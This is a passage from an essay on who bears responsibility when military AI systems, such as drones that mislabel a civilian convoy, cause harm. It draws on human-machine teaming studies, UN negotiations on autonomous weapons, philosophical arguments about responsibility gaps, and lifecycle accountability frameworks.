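Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, have worked on how to build teams that meet such conditions. They use team design patterns, which are reusable plans for dividing work that can also show when a task passes from one member to another. Architects and programmers use patterns similarly, to avoid solving a familiar problem from scratch each time.

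Some patterns allocate morally loaded tasks, meaning decisions that put values such as life or fairness at stake. One pattern might reserve all of these decisions for people, while another might let the machine make them after somebody has told it which values to apply. The choice directly affects responsibility because it determines who, if anyone, considers the moral question at the time.

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared three patterns in a simulated pandemic. The participants were a small group of health-care professionals. Each worked with a software agent to decide which patients should go to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, under time pressure and with too few beds to follow all the medical guidelines. The patterns gave the agent progressively more to do:

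- The agent gave advice, and the professional decided about every patient.
- The agent dealt with some patients itself and passed the morally sensitive cases to the professional.
- The agent decided about all the patients, using moral preferences that it had obtained from the professional beforehand.

The professionals found the simulation believable. They felt in control of the team's moral behavior when they could see the consequences quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences emerged much later. During the task, they made little use of the agent's explanations for its decisions, though they afterwards called the explanations useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the agent may have been the reason.

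These results concern how much control people felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had. The study was also small, and hospital triage is very different from an air attack. Still, the results should worry people who want commanders to do their moral reasoning in advance. The third pattern is close to Devitt's advance control directive, and a commander who sets a machine's limits may not learn what it did until days later. Feeling less responsible would not excuse that commander, but it might make the preparation less careful.

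A later study from the same research programme, *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the person in an advisory pattern corrects a faulty adviser. It again used pandemic patients, and the agent gave some participants sound advice and others biased advice. The study was exploratory, and its data suggest that people may not have had enough control to correct the bias. These results suggest that a chart of who decides what can overstate a person's influence, even in the advisory pattern, which leaves every decision to the person and so would seem to satisfy the freedom condition easily.

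TNO has also applied the approach to soldiers. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2024), van Diggelen and colleagues treat control as something that several people exercise over a long period, both before and during a mission. Their case study of soldiers and robots on a search-and-rescue task describes what such a team could look like, but does not measure whether its members would be better able to answer for a failure.

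### Supervising or teaming with foundation models

Most of this work assumes a machine with a fairly definite job. Foundation models, which are large models trained on vast datasets, fit this assumption less well because the same model can write orders, summarise intelligence or describe a photograph. It may also give two different answers to the same question.

In *Human control of AI systems* (2024), Andreas Tsamados, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo review two ways people might control systems built on such models, with examples from defence and security. Under supervisory control, a person sets the machine's task, watches it and intervenes when it goes wrong. In human-machine teaming, control comes from how people and machines work together and adjust to one another.

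A supervisor must be able to recognise when something is going wrong. That is feasible if a machine fails in a few known ways, such as a drone drifting off its route. It is much harder if the machine has very general abilities and its mistakes are as fluent as its correct answers. Tsamados and his colleagues conclude that it is better to understand control as the product of several agents working together than as the work of a human supervisor alone.

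The article makes a good case against relying on supervision alone, but it reviews ideas and does not test a team. Teaming doesn't make a model's answers more predictable. It may also weaken tracing, because if control belongs to the collaboration as a whole, each person can say that somebody else's part failed. A commander who adopts this approach would still have to name someone who understands the model's weaknesses and knows that he or she will be asked about them.

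### The condition in the UN talks

States have been trying to write a similar condition into international rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties regulate or ban weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. The parties work by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

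The fullest wording is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December. The experts wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States should ensure it in several ways:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible for its use can anticipate and control its effects, for example by restricting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
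- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the phrase was previously among the provisions on existing humanitarian law. The chair moved it to the part of the draft on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggested that the phrase might add to the law that already binds commanders. Some states were keen to deny this.

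The December draft makes states and individuals responsible "at all times" for their decisions about these weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This is consistent with Kraska's view. To promote responsibility, the draft also asks states to provide understandable interfaces, instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. These measures fit the view that responsibility depends on certain conditions. The draft doesn't explain what happens to a commander whose state failed to provide them, though it does require states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

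In its *Statement on Box V*, delivered in March 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The UN General Assembly had expressed a milder form of this idea in resolution 80/57, stressing the role of humans in the use of force as a way to ensure responsibility and accountability.

By July the experts had a draft report that required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep this requirement and the detailed measures on human judgment. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.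 The ICRC's example of an object that is not military by nature is a civilian bus that has carried soldiers and then gone back to ordinary use. A weapon that attacks buses carrying soldiers may hit one that no longer does. The same problem arises with lorries on a road that both troops and refugees use.

The text became weaker in the first days of September. In an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that because it is difficult to ensure that people understand something, the draft would now ensure only that it "can be understood". He had also amended two paragraphs to reflect states' differing obligations, and cut one of them to its essence to avoid interfering in internal matters. The shortened paragraph may be the provision on investigating incidents, although he did not say so.

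The change from "understood" to "can be understood" matters for commanders because a state could meet the second standard with an excellent manual that no commander has read. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept a person who is merely in a position to understand, but they require that there be such a person.

The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes it as significantly watered down, since it still affirms human control and judgment but drops the July wording on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory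 meeting. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the text is not binding and that Washington had sought flexibility in the passages on human judgment.

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the conference settled on "develop". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers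 such as the United States and Russia.

So far, this process has given commanders no new obligations. The convoy drones cannot engage a target, so the December draft would not cover them anyway, just as the American definition does not.

### Can anyone test the conditions?

A sceptic may object that context-appropriate control is too vague to use, since states have given it different meanings. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that in 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selected a target, and which features of the context determined how much control was necessary and when. These are basic questions, and the group had already been discussing the matter for years. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September 2026 that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal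 standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

If every state can declare its own practice appropriate, the phrase does not rule out any practice. It is also unfair to commanders, who need to know before a mission whether they will be responsible for what happens.

The law already uses standards like this. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care without a statute that lists every careless act. Walker-Munro and Assaad borrow "reasonably practicable" from a field where inspectors and courts apply it routinely. But courts gave such words their meaning through many cases, and there are hardly any cases about military AI. Secrecy will also keep some of the evidence out of court.

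*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) tries to make the tracking and tracing conditions more precise by translating them into four properties that a developer can work towards. One is an explicit description of the morally loaded situations in which the system may operate. Another is that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) asked a focus group of five experts how to measure control in a team where a robot hands moral decisions to a person. The group thought that measures of performance and how well people understood the situation could show whether tracing held, but that good outcomes alone would not prove control, because one has to find out why the team achieved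 them.

Testers could run a similar test on the convoy team by staging 100 convoys of covered lorries, half carrying soldiers and half carrying civilians. If the pilots attacked 45 of the military convoys and 44 of the civilian ones, the team would barely track the difference, whereas with 45 and 2 it would track it fairly well. Before the trial, the testers could ask the commander to predict the results. A commander who expected no attacks on civilians and then saw 44 did not understand the team, even if certified as trained.

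The conditions are at least partly testable. A test cannot determine whether two mistaken attacks in fifty are acceptable, or how accurate a commander's prediction must be before we call it understanding. Somebody has to set those thresholds, and should do so before the mission, because people who know about the dead refugees will think almost any precaution would have been reasonable. The negotiators in Geneva have avoided setting them, but an individual army could still do so in its own rules, and its commanders would then know what standard they had to meet.

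### Three versions of the convoy team

On this view, there is no single verdict on the convoy, because the answer depends on how the team is built and the published case leaves out most of the relevant facts.

Suppose first that the cockpit showed only labels. The commander had read test reports in which the drones mislabelled civilian lorries, but did not require the pilot to look at the road, though this was possible. The pilot did not know about the errors and had little reason to suspect them. Most of the blame belongs to the commander, who knew the relevant facts and was free to choose an available alternative. Walker-Munro and Assaad might still assign the pilot some blame for attacking without a visual check, if one was practicable.

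In another version of the case, the cockpit display shows the drones' pictures and confidence levels, the pilot has practised with the drones for months, and the commander has ordered a visual check whenever a convoy might include civilians. The pilot has time for the check but skips it. The commander has built a team that could have responded to the refugees, so the pilot carries most of the blame. The commander would share it only if earlier flights had shown that pilots were skipping checks.

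In a third version, headquarters orders the commander to use the drones, and the procurement office keeps their error rates secret, even from a commander who asks. The commander doesn't know how often the drones make mistakes and has little choice about using them. Kraska would still require the commander to give an account, but people who hold the view described here would not blame the commander for the deaths. They would hold responsible the officials who understood the drones' weaknesses and sent them into service without a warning.

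If those officials did not understand the drones either, tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the team was not under meaningful human control and should not have flown. We could then question whoever approved a system that nobody understood. This doesn't help when a well-tested system fails in a way that no test revealed, a case that Kraska's argument also left open.

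## The view that nobody can fairly be blamed

Some philosophers think that when a well-tested system causes serious harm by failing in a way that no test revealed, there may be nobody who deserves blame. In their view, an army that blames the commander anyway treats him or her unjustly.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carroll also raised the problem for military readers in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication. He asked who would be responsible if a drone mistook a civilian convoy for a military target. He thinks armies can narrow the responsibility gap with better records, training and clearer duties, but may never close it.

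### Matthias on machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the rule that people are responsible only for what they can control. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If you burn your house down with one, you are at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

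Sometimes nobody has control of a machine. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard the crossing was, and uses both to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say that the software chose the route, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on facts the vehicle gathered after it landed.

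Testing is of limited help. Engineers cannot inspect a neural network to find out what it has failed to learn, and if the machine keeps learning while it works, earlier test results may no longer apply. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make mistakes. Matthias gives the example of lift software that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at the best level, but could not have predicted this wait.

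Matthias thinks modern societies cannot manage without learning machines, so he does not conclude that people should give them up. He wants a moral and legal way to deal with the responsibility gap that doesn't punish people for what they could not control.

The convoy drones may be easier to control than Matthias's lifts. If their software stopped learning before they entered service, testers could examine a fixed product, and the commander could learn something about the next flight from a good record, though how much depends on evidence about opaque systems. Matthias also requires a great deal of control before anyone can be blamed. A hunter who fires into a wood without looking cannot control whether anyone is standing there, but we blame the hunter for firing. Matthias partly sees this, since he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning. He treats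 that as a separate issue, but it may be the central one for a commander, whose main decision is whether to use the machine at all.

### Sparrow's argument against using the weapons

Robert Sparrow drew a much stronger conclusion. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft under the direction of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has made no targeting error. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they don't justify the killing. His argument runs as follows:

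1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it cannot justly answer for its choice either.
4. The weapon itself cannot answer for anything.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

*What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) distinguishes this kind of argument from worries that the weapons will spread or that states will abuse them. Better treaties or governments might remove those worries, but they would not make it fair to hold anyone responsible for a death.

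Sparrow defends the first premise as a matter of respect. If nobody takes responsibility for killing our enemies, he says, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that the rules of war require people to whom they can apply. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

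The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, its programmers are at some point no more responsible for its actions than parents are for those of their grown children. Sparrow argues that the weapon itself can't be responsible either, because responsibility implies that punishment could be appropriate, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would satisfy only our wish for revenge. A robot that could suffer would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

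Whether the commander can be blamed depends on the third premise, which Sparrow limits more than people often notice. He agrees that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible if the shells land in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk. If autonomous weapons were merely unpredictable, he thinks the officer might be responsible for them in the same way. The premise therefore applies only to a machine whose choice of target is its own in some deeper sense, so that the commander's orders influence the choice without determining it. Sparrow describes machines that form and revise their own beliefs and values, and he admits that this freedom "must remain somewhat mysterious". He did not think any weapon of the time had it.

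The convoy drones do not seem to have the kind of autonomy Sparrow's argument depends on. They sorted vehicles because people had given them that job, and they got it wrong. Sparrow discusses a closer case, in which software shows a fighter pilot icons that mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icons are wrong, but he doesn't answer. Matthias's argument about prediction is therefore more relevant to the convoy than Sparrow's argument about autonomy.

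Sparrow's conclusion also contains a tension. If it is wrong to use a weapon for which nobody can answer, we can blame a commander who chooses to use one. A defender of Sparrow could reply that this is blame for taking a risk, which the commander would deserve even if the weapon had hurt nobody, and that it does not make anyone responsible for the deaths. That reply is consistent, but it makes the gap look less alarming, because relatives of the dead could still learn that somebody had wrongly risked their family's lives.

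### Moral crumple zones

When no one is clearly to blame for a failure, the public may blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this danger after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators concluded from misleading readings that there was too much water, and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Newspapers blamed human error. It later emerged that the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident, and had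 chosen not to shut the reactor down.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misunderstood the situation and stalled the aircraft, which hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later with 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that the pilots had spent most of their flying hours watching automated systems, and that manual flying skills decay without practice.

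Elish notes that American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although designers and software now share control of it. Kraska's rule for commanders has the same form. The similarity doesn't refute Kraska, since a duty to answer isn't the same as blame, but it shows how easily the public could treat that duty as blame. An army could protect a weapons programme by pointing to the officer who had formally accepted responsibility for the mission.

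Blame does not always fall on operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Her small selection of cases shows that moral crumple zones occur, but not how often. The cases also give little support to the claim that nobody deserves blame, because in each accident she finds designers, managers or regulators who had at least as much control as the operator.

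### Does the commander still direct the machine?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks talk of responsibility gaps makes robots sound too independent. A military robot works with people towards goals people have set, so he treats its actions as part of a collaboration for which the human who supervises and directs it is responsible. In the convoy case, the pilot would be responsible for the attack and the commander for the mission.

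This is a good answer to Sparrow's picture of a weapon with values of its own, but a weaker answer to Matthias, who can agree that the commander directed the team and still ask whether the commander could have known that the label was wrong. The Air France pilots were officially in charge of their aircraft but did not understand what it was doing.

Johannes Himmelreich argues that the case for a gap falsely assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. In his view, superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the chain of command for a solution. The convoy commander could have kept the drones on the ground, and the pilot would then not have attacked on the basis of their report.

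A defender of the gap can reply that this control is crude. The commander could prevent every attack, or allow attacks and hope that the drones picked the right vehicles, but could not ensure that they attacked only those. Himmelreich is correct that the power to withhold a weapon is real control, and it is enough for blame when the commander has reason to expect a disaster. But a finance minister who could have refused to pay for the drones had the same power. To explain why the commander deserves more blame than the minister, we need to know what each could have foreseen.

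Sparrow supports his view with a comparison to child soldiers. Children make real choices, so their officers don't fully control them, but they are too young to be morally responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, find this comparison unconvincing. They agree that parents may not be responsible for a terrible crime by their ten-year-old if they could not have foreseen it. But someone who hands a child a rifle and leads the child into battle knows what may happen. Similarly, they argue, a learner driver's partial competence doesn't excuse someone who gives the learner the keys to a car and stays at home.

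The comparison supports blaming commanders who use machines they know are unfit for the task. It gives little support for blaming a commander whose drone has passed its test, since a driving instructor is usually not to blame when a former student who is now licensed crashes.

### Bridges, drugs and tolerable risk

Simpson and Müller offer a different reply for machines that have passed their tests, one that accepts part of the argument. They ask how we assign blame when a bridge collapses. If someone drove a 7-ton lorry over a bridge with a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if the bridge met a proper standard and fell in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody may have done anything wrong, because nobody had a duty to build a bridge that could survive everything.

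Simpson and Müller call the required standard of reliability the "tolerance level" and apply it to weapons. Public authorities must set the standard, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. If they all do so and the weapon still kills a civilian, the death is a tragedy, but nobody is to blame for it. Simpson and Müller therefore think there is a gap in blame, but they deny that the gap makes the weapon wrong to use.

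The standard cannot be whatever an army finds convenient. Let *r*₁ be the risk of unjust death that enemy civilians face from an all-human force, and *r*₂ the risk they face from a force with robots. Simpson and Müller require *r*₂ to be lower than *r*₁, and also as low as technology allows. It isn't enough to reduce the total number of deaths, because a policy can do that by endangering a minority. They illustrate this with 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying:

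| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect some people more than others | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The policy with 11 expected deaths multiplies the risk to a million people by five, and those people could reasonably object. Under the policy with 10, some people gain more than others but nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think acceptable robots would resemble this policy. The attacker's soldiers would face no risk because they would stay at home, and the enemy's civilians would face less risk than before.

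Whether real robots would meet the condition is an empirical question, and Simpson and Müller acknowledge that experts disagree about it. The condition concerns the risk from the whole campaign, so a lower error rate per mission may not be enough to meet it. Suppose human crews wrongly attack one civilian convoy in every 200 missions, and crews with drones attack one in 400. If the drones are so cheap that the army flies 1,000 missions instead of 200, it can expect to attack 2.5 civilian convoys instead of one, and the drones would fail the condition.

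Matthias anticipated this kind of answer and rejected it, saying that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against a mistake, and so does not help to decide who is responsible for one. That seems right about individual mistakes, but Simpson and Müller use the statistic to decide whether anyone did wrong by putting the machine into service. They compare the machine to an anti-malarial drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the company should have withheld the drug, though the company may still owe that patient compensation.

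Sparrow already accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war. If he objects that a refugee's family needs more than a favourable ratio, he has to explain why a rare, well-regulated malfunction is worse than a rare, well-regulated misfire. His best explanation is that the machine chose its victims, but this relies again on the mysterious kind of autonomy that the convoy drones lack.

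### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another way to close the gap is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree that neither the programmer nor the robot can be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does, and that it would be unfair to hold a commander responsible afterwards. They propose that a president or senior general accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapons do, as a condition of holding the post. They call this a "blank check".

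The officer would trade some freedom for the prestige of high office, and would receive the praise if the weapons did well. Champagne and Tonkens compare the officer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what the crew do even when nothing the captain did caused it. They admit that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, but think that free and informed consent removes the unfairness. Anyone who forced an officer to sign would become responsible in that officer's place. If nobody was willing to sign, the weapons should not be deployed. Champagne and Tonkens expect the prospect of punishment to make officers careful. They do not endorse the weapons themselves.

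Consent may be less free than this suggests. If accepting the blank check is a condition of the post, an officer with 25 years of service must sign or give up the promotion. Senior officers accept other burdens on those terms, so the pressure probably doesn't make their consent worthless. But it makes refusal a weaker safeguard, because an army can promote whoever is least worried about signing.

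Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed a more restricted version in 2022. *A Moral Bind?* (2023) explains that they would allow autonomous weapons only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit", because the person hopes that nothing will go wrong but accepts the blame if something does. The person must accept the blame as an individual and as a judgment on their own character, not just because of their rank, and the judgment must be fair.

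Taddeo and Blanchard think that a person may take this gambit with non-lethal weapons but not with lethal ones. They classify a weapon by what an army uses it for, so a weapon meant only to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal even if it ends up killing someone. This distinction is awkward if an officer sends an autonomous weapon against lorries that seem empty but have refugees asleep inside. The gambit is permitted because the officer means only to destroy equipment, and although that purpose matters morally, it does not protect the refugees.

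### Does agreeing to be blamed make a person blameworthy?

Two hypothetical commanders have the same drones, test reports and orders, but only one has signed a declaration accepting responsibility for everything the drones do. Both missions end with the deaths of refugees. The signature gives superiors and the refugees' relatives a claim against the commander who signed. But both commanders took the same care, and it is hard to see how the signature could make the signer's conduct worse.

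Signing a loan guarantee has a similar effect. If your friend stops paying, you owe the bank the money, but you have not been dishonest. Refusing to sign a declaration also doesn't protect a commander from blame, since one who ignored reports of mislabelled lorries would still be at fault.

Champagne and Tonkens reply that a person can answer for an act without having caused it, and that just war theory requires somebody whom an army can fairly punish. Consent can make some penalties fair, including the loss of a command, but not all of them. No court would let a man serve his brother's prison sentence because he had volunteered. Champagne and Tonkens could point out that the commander, unlike the volunteer, sent the weapon into action. That difference matters, but it means that the decision to use the weapon justifies the blame, and the commander's signed consent adds little.

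The moral gambit fits this better, because it ties the blame to a choice made under uncertainty. It still has a problem with luck. If two commanders take the same gamble with the same care and only one kills refugees, their choices were equally good or bad. People tend to judge the unlucky commander more harshly, as they do drunk drivers who hit somebody, and philosophers disagree about whether they are right. But drunk drivers are at fault before they hit anyone. Bad luck cannot turn a reasonable gamble into a fault, and a commander who gambles recklessly is to blame without having accepted anything.

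Accepting responsibility in advance is still useful because it establishes who must explain the deaths and gives that person a reason to read the test reports. Signing without reading them would itself be a fault. But this is a stricter form of the command accountability that armed forces already have, and it does not settle whether anyone can fairly be blamed for the deaths.

### The convoy after a blameless failure

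People who think there is a responsibility gap do not excuse every commander who uses an opaque machine. Sparrow says programmers are to blame if they were negligent, and the same should apply to officers who ignore known errors.

The responsibility gap arises only if that kind of fault is absent. In the version of the case where the drones had an excellent record and the pilot's visual check showed only covered lorries, Matthias would say that nobody had enough control over the label to deserve blame for it. Sparrow's argument is harder to apply because the drones had no aims of their own and a person fired the weapon. He could treat the deaths as an accident of war, and they would not then support his case for a ban.

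Simpson and Müller would judge the case by the record of the whole fleet, since one mistake cannot show whether the drones were safe enough to use. In their view, nobody is to blame if the drones met the safety standard, but the authorities are to blame if they never set one. A general who had accepted responsibility in advance for whatever the drones did would have to answer for the attack in either case, but accepting that responsibility would not show that the general had done anything wrong.

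Elish's examples suggest that the public might not wait for the fleet's record. The pilot fired, and reporters would probably name the pilot first. If the pilot and the commander had both done all that anyone could reasonably ask, an inquiry could explain to the refugees' relatives how the attack had happened, and the state could compensate them, but nobody could truthfully tell them whose fault it was.

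## The view that responsibility is shared by makers, buyers and the state

Some researchers think responsibility should be shared among everyone who made decisions about an autonomous system, because the search for one responsible commander starts too late, when people have the least control over the machine. An inquiry that clears a drone's pilot and commander, for example, may also need to question the people who chose the pictures used to train it to recognise lorries, the people who decided that its test results were good enough, and the official who signed the purchase. One legal proposal would also make the state pay even if none of these people did anything wrong.

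### Control before the mission

Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, would ask what happens if a person permits the use of an autonomous system that then harms civilians, and who was responsible for that system at each earlier stage. They object to the more usual question of what happens if the system misidentifies a target, because it makes the machine sound like the decision-maker and people only then ask which human to blame.

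Conn and Bode contrast autonomous systems with conventional weapons, for which most of the existing law was written. If a shell lands in the wrong place, the cause is usually a mistake by the people who fired it, a mistake in its design or purchase, or physical damage, and investigators can usually tell which. AI software is harder to predict, and nobody can call back a drone that has lost its radio link. But the people who design, test and buy the software can still change or reject it, so Conn and Bode conclude that people have more control early in a system's life than when it is in use. They agree that political and military leaders must answer for decisions to use force, but point out that those leaders depend on what earlier decision-makers recorded.

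The argument is stronger on control than on knowledge. Engineers can retrain the drones, which the commander cannot do, but they don't know which road the drones will fly over in three years' time, as the commander will. This makes it a better argument for sharing responsibility than for moving all of it to the engineers.

### Nine stages and their records

Conn and Bode take their nine stages from *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle*, a 2024 white paper they helped write for IEEE, the engineering standards body. They name the decision-makers for only some of the stages. The other entries in the table's middle column reflect how armed forces commonly divide such work, and the last column suggests what an investigator could ask to see.

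| Stage | Who is likely to decide | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Military leaders, manufacturers, AI researchers and possibly policymakers | Statement of purpose, requirements, first legal and ethical assessment |
| Research and development | Engineers and data teams | Sources of training data, design choices, analysis of hazards |
| Procurement and acquisition | Procurement officials and suppliers | Contract, evidence of the supplier's competence, signed approval |
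| Testing and evaluation | Testers and independent checkers | Results, including failures and untested conditions |
| Training and fitting the system to its users | Trainers and interface designers | Course records, trials with real users |
| Political and strategic decisions | Ministers and the most senior officers | Authorisation and limits on use |
| Operational command | Headquarters commanders | Mission orders and risk assessments |
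| Tactical use | Local commanders and operators | Messages, system logs and cockpit recordings |
| Review, reuse or retirement | Senior officers, engineers and investigators | Incident reports, decisions to change or withdraw the system |

Some work, including risk assessment, testing, training and the transfer of knowledge between groups, continues through every stage. Conn and Bode consider this work, along with the first and fifth stages, the most important for establishing responsibility. At the fifth stage, they would ask whether users know the system's limits and receive its data in a form and at a speed they can follow. If the answer is no and something goes wrong, it may be unreasonable to hold the operator or even the commander accountable, and people who made earlier decisions may be responsible instead.

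The US Department of Defense has adopted a standard that could expose such problems before a system enters service. It rates "human readiness" from 1 to 9, alongside the older scale of technological maturity. The convoy drones might have had finished software but a low human readiness rating, because nobody had tested the cockpit display with busy pilots. An official who approved them anyway would have left evidence of that choice.

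Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, warn that a list of stages can become a checklist that gives the appearance of oversight without preventing harm. They also note that engineers use "lifecycle" for an orderly sequence from planning to disposal, while lawyers and social scientists often mean the continuing interaction between people, institutions and machines. A fault in that interaction may not belong to any stage. For example, pilots might check the drones' labels less and less as good results accumulate, although nobody decided that they should. Dorsey and colleagues therefore want records that start with the decision whether to build the system and continue through its use, including how people actually review its output.

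Armed forces and their advisers are taking up the idea. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), an American think tank, urges the US defence department to adopt a common framework with similar stages. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers "all stages of the technology lifecycle". The idea is also compatible with strong command. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), who later helped develop the proposal for meaningful human command, define responsible AI partly by whether people can trace actions and account for them across a system's life.

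### The accountability surface

Good records don't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Arthur Holland Michel adapts a term from computer security, where the "attack surface" is the extent to which hackers can get into a system. A military's accountability surface is the degree to which it can hold people to account for undue harm. Every person, decision and piece of software involved in an attack is a point at which accountability can take hold or fail. A larger attack surface is bad, but a larger accountability surface is good. (The metaphor isn't entirely tidy, since Holland Michel also describes the surface as a measure of the gaps.)

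The term replaces a yes-or-no question with one of degree. An army may punish the wrong person, or give a soldier only a stern talking-to for a decision that killed several civilians. It may also hold nobody to account when fairly simple equipment fails, such as a drone camera whose picture is too coarse for the crew to see that the people on the screen are not soldiers. Holland Michel would therefore ask whether each new tool, autonomous or not, will expand or shrink the surface.

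Holland Michel expects automation to reduce accountability because errors spread from one decision to the next. Suppose software wrongly detects a military column. A planner gives the column a high priority, another officer assigns aircraft to it, and a pilot attacks. If none of them could have detected the error, each can fairly say they relied on the step before. Like Matthias, Holland Michel doesn't think the blame can simply pass to the makers either, since engineers who acted in good faith could not have fixed a fault nobody knew about. He also rejects the reply that automated systems may make fewer mistakes, because an army can do less harm and still fail to answer for the harm it does.

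He advises listing, before anyone uses a system, the ways it and its users might fail, and deciding who would answer for each failure. The armed forces would also need a plan for failures not on the list.

### The British scheme

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, puts some of this into practice. It states that an AI system's behaviour is not solely the operator's responsibility. The people who govern a project have to identify who is responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as whether the training data is correct. The directive does not prescribe a post for every stage, because the ministry considered its projects too varied, but it does impose specific duties:

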